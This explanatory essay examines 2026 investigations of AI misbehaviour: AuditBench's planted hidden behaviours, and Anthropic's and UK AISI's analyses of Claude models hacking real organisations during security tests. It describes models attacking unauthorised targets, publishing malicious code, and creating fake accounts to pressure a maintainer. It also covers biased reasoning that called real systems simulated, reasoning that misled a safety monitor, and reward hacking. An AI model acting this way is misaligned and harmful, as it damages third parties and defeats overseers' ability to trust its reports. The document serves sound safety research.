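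Greenblatt acknowledges that he gives models unusually hard tasks with little supervision, and that some of his examples may reflect a lack of ability. He gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year. His argument still shows a gap in the list of ten cases, because ordinary overselling is too common and dull to attract the kind of study a blackmail threat does.

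Investigations of alarming behaviour increasingly depend on AI to read long transcripts. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes believed misleading reports by other models, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. An AI investigator with the same habits as the models that wrote those reports might claim to have investigated thoroughly when it had not.

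### Planting behaviours to test the investigators

Nobody knows for certain why Kimi got round the check, so there is no known answer to compare with the investigators'. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by planting hidden behaviours in models and testing whether an investigator could find them. The 14 behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each one in copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by training them either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

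The investigator was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of investigations succeeded. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write many different texts for the model under investigation to continue outside the usual chat format, where the training not to confess might have less effect.

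The success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Real models mostly learn bad habits from training on behaviour rather than on descriptions of it, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to real cases.

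Different tools also found different behaviours. Giving the investigator summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in long staged conversations, slightly lowered its overall success rate, to 30.9%. But with the summaries, it spotted excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using conversation alone. It spotted a planted concern with animal welfare less often, in 37 attempts rather than 60. Overseers who rely on one tool may therefore keep missing the same kind of behaviour, however often they repeat the search.

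Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the easier models but little with the harder ones. Sometimes the investigator, Haiku 4.5, had useful evidence but failed to use it or could not separate it from irrelevant results. Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, so a stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. Each investigation allowed ten guesses, and most guesses were wrong even when the investigation counted as a success. AuditBench also tests whether investigators can identify what a model tends to do, not why it did a particular thing, which is the question in model forensics.

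The model forensics post proposes a closer test, in which two models take the same bad action but only one does so knowingly. In a rough version the investigators tried, a model has to pay back a friend. One copy has secret instructions to send the money to a stranger whose email address differs from the friend's by a single letter. The other has no such instructions, but it pays the stranger by mistake because the investigators have replaced the friend's address with the stranger's throughout its records. A good forensic report should incriminate the first copy and clear the second. Running many such pairs would show how often investigators get the motive right and how often they blame a model that was only confused.

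## How Anthropic revised its account of Claude's break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests, and it put most of the blame on a fault in the tests. In September, after questioning the models and resampling their sessions, it concluded that the models' own behaviour was also to blame.

The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models could reach the real internet. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests, and had not told the models which systems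 they were allowed to attack. It eventually found four incidents, in seven runs.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Failed to find the flag, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program in a public software library, where 15 outside systems installed it, then entered a security company's database | The library removed the program within an hour, and the session later timed out |
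| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then attacked another company's system nearby | It recognised the company as real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to give up but could not, then broke into another organisation's machine | It used up the amount of text it was allowed to write |

### The July explanation

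Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found the first three incidents by the next. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic reasoned that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise, because it had told them there was no internet. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

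Some evidence in the same account did not fit this explanation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

Critics on LessWrong objected before Anthropic had released any transcripts, mainly because it treated Claude's chain of thought as a reliable record of what Claude believed. They argued that a model trained to finish tasks might settle on whatever belief allowed it to continue. They also pointed out that the newest model had scanned about 9,000 targets before it stopped, and that the three models had faced different situations, so nobody could rank their behaviour. One critic suggested adding a line such as "this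 looks like the real world" to a model's reasoning to see whether the attack stopped. Others were more sympathetic to Anthropic because none of the models had set out to harm real people.

The critics had used only what Anthropic had published, so Anthropic could have seen the same problems in July. It later explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a good reason to publish the facts early, but Anthropic could have waited to interpret them. OPERA's physicists reported that their neutrinos had arrived early, but didn't offer an explanation.

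Anthropic began to change its verdict on 31 August, when it named two failings in the models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) but left open how much the models had known. In its full assessment of 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It called the two failings *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and *recklessness*, or continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

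### Evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. It took the outputs Mythos 5 had received from other computers during the incident and showed each one separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three of the outputs, or about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

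The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question, while for the incident itself it could only count what Mythos 5 happened to write. The copies also had not seen the instructions saying that there was no internet, which gave Mythos 5 a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. But that reason should have counted for less as evidence built up. Suppose Mythos 5 was initially 99.9% sure that everything was simulated, and each output that looked real was four times as likely on the real internet. If the outputs were independent, five of them, with none pointing the other way, would have lowered its confidence to about 50%. Outputs from one session are not fully independent, but Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions.

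Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic restarted the session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers were yes. That share fell to around 15% some 180 actions later and was close to zero when the model published the program. It rose to about 30% to 40% near the end, after the software had replaced the long record of the session with a summary.

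Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note. When it gave some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when challenged.

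Anthropic lists limits for both methods. The chain of thought is incomplete because models do not write down everything that affects their actions. Models' answers to questions change with the wording, and a general question often gets a different answer from a pointed one.

### What changed its words and what changed its actions

If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by adding such evidence to the record, such as more convincing security certificates, and resampling what came next. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the added evidence raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its rate of actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

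When Anthropic added a line saying plainly that the machine was on the public internet and was not a copy, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the program. This makes it unlikely that Mythos 5 was simply indifferent to real harm. It seems to have continued as long as the evidence left any room for doubt that the machine was real.

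That is enough to justify the charge of recklessness, whatever the model believed. Under the rule p > C/L, even a 5% chance that the victims were real was a reason to stop, because stopping would only have left an exercise unfinished.

The other two models that Anthropic studied closely responded to different changes.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Kept engaging with the real company in about 69% of reruns |
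| Opus 4.7 | Proof that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | A fictional company name in place of the real one | Stopped in 0% |
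| Internal research model | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more proof of this made no difference. It assumed that it had permission because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise, and it questioned that assumption in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. Belief in a simulation therefore could not explain the behaviour of both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

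Resampling also has limits. Anthropic's edits could not perfectly reproduce the original environment, and the record still contained the model's earlier actions, which may have made it more likely to continue. This effect can be strong. In another experiment, Anthropic added a reminder that Mythos 5 should interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three steps since. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a tendency to continue what it is already doing. But adding signs that the environment was real also failed to change the model's actions at an earlier point, before it had done anything harmful.

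Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with a tool that translates it into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real, although the model had not written this. Using a second tool, Anthropic found slightly more signs of uncertainty when Mythos 5 called something simulated than in comparable text. Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence, because the first tool can invent things and the second scores only single words. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading.

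Anthropic's researchers still trust the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions most, because they have more experience interpreting them. They now have other evidence to check both against, though their trust is a little surprising after July. The reasoning could also mislead software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

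### A reassuring stop

In July Anthropic had seen the internal research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. The resampling made it look more like luck, because in 94.5% of reruns from the moment the model recognised the real company, it was still attacking ten actions later. Overseers can therefore misread unexpectedly good behaviour as well as unexpectedly bad behaviour, and they have less reason to check the good behaviour.

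Anthropic notes that a model with a low chance of stopping at any one point could still become likely to stop over many actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if a model that continues once tends to continue every time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

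Anthropic had also suggested in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. In September it tested this by restarting nine models from the same points in the records, as one of the critics had proposed. The newer models did better overall, but not in every situation. From the point where Mythos 5 settled on its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, most of the others in 53% to 67%, and the newer Opus 5 in all of them. From the point where the internal research model began attacking its neighbours, that model and Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

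As with OpenAI's message boards, the setup was at fault as well as the models. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but the command did not work.

### A second team sees the same thing

All four incidents involved Irregular's tests, so they could not show how Mythos 5 would behave without that company's mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had seen similar behaviour in its own test. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so the misunderstanding with Irregular could not have caused the behaviour there.

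UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, in 43 attempts. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

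UK AISI published its first report on 4 August, five days after Anthropic had mainly blamed the test environment. In the deleted-folder example, an independent repeat of this kind raised the probability of a wrong picture from 15% to 85%. But the two sets of tests were not fully independent, since both used hacking exercises with safeguards switched off. They are therefore better evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in such exercises than in ordinary use.

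UK AISI then rebuilt its test as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often called its victims simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. That behaviour is harder to explain as an honest mistake than anything in Anthropic's experiments. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

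Bad behaviour in simulations is harder to interpret because a model that calls its surroundings fake may be right. Anthropic built its own simulated hacking exercise, which could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, a later version. Every model that took such an action had first described at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. The July incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 had used the same justification on the real internet.

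### A difference within the usual variation

Anthropic had a faint warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, the first with a few early *alignment environments*, which are tasks designed to teach good conduct. In one kind, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting this. Anthropic trained the second version without these environments and also penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions. Anthropic was unsure how good the environments were and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

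The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before. Staff found this version much more usable, so it became Mythos 5.

A difference within the usual variation can still be real. Suppose a test measures how often a model misbehaves, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The first version of the model scores 10% and the second 13%. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a 3-point gap is within the usual variation. The table compares how well different true gaps would explain the observed gap, assuming the variation is normally distributed.

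| True gap between the versions | Likelihood of the observed gap, compared with no true gap |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 3 points | 1.28 |
| 6 points | 1 |
| 9 points | 0.47 |

The observed gap is exactly as likely if the second version is 6 points worse as if the two are equally good, so the result should not change the odds between those two possibilities. A 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −5 to 11 points. If the second version were 6 points worse, a test like this would still give a difference within the usual variation about 71% of the time.

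Anthropic also had reason to expect the second version to behave worse, because that version lacked training meant to improve its conduct. If Anthropic had thought that no gap and a gap of 6 points were equally likely, its best estimate after the test would still have been a gap of 3 points. The company could reasonably have accepted that gap in exchange for a more useful model, but it would have had to count the gap as a drawback.

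More testing might have settled the question, but Anthropic does not say whether it meant variation from the test or from the training. If the variation came from the test, averaging 16 repeats for each version would have cut the standard deviation of the difference from 4.2 points to about 1.1. If it came from the training, repeating the test would not have helped, and training each version several times would have been very expensive.

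Anthropic now calls leaving out the alignment environments a mistake caused by imperfect information, and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. It has since taken a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. This shows that such training can help, but not how well the rejected first version would have done, because that version had only a few early environments.

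### Dismissed flags and notes to a reviewer

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. But in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it found that the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

Automated monitors had been flagging faulty tasks, but people had to decide what to do about each flag. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents, but it has not shown that dismissing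 any particular flag did.

In February the company had responded much more firmly to a small oddity. While training an earlier model, Mythos Preview, staff noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. The notes were harmless in themselves, but like ChatGPT's goblins, they were hard to explain if training was working as intended. Anthropic found the problem early enough to return to a version of the model that had not learned the habit.

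### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

The July account was based on a search of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent that did the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they included the fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

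Finding the four known incidents was a useful check, but a search that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Claude's part in the review is another weakness, since one of Anthropic's monitors had accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. The reviewing model could have made the same mistake, though Anthropic doesn't say whether that model read the other models' reasoning.

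### A known failing, but worse

Anthropic regards the incidents as more severe cases of failings it already knew about. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices after calling it unethical, and Mythos Preview had recklessly searched a computer for passwords. In the break-ins, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything from overseers.

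This seems a fair description of what the models did, but a familiar kind of behaviour can still show that the overseers' picture is wrong. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. Similarly, Morton Thiokol knew that hot gas eroded the shuttle's O-rings but was badly wrong about how deep the damage could go.

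METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, so a reassuring result from those methods is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

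The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's investigation of the break-ins themselves is a separate project. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing staff to share confidential information with it. That is much broader access than OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration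 at Anthropic in October 2026*, is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.
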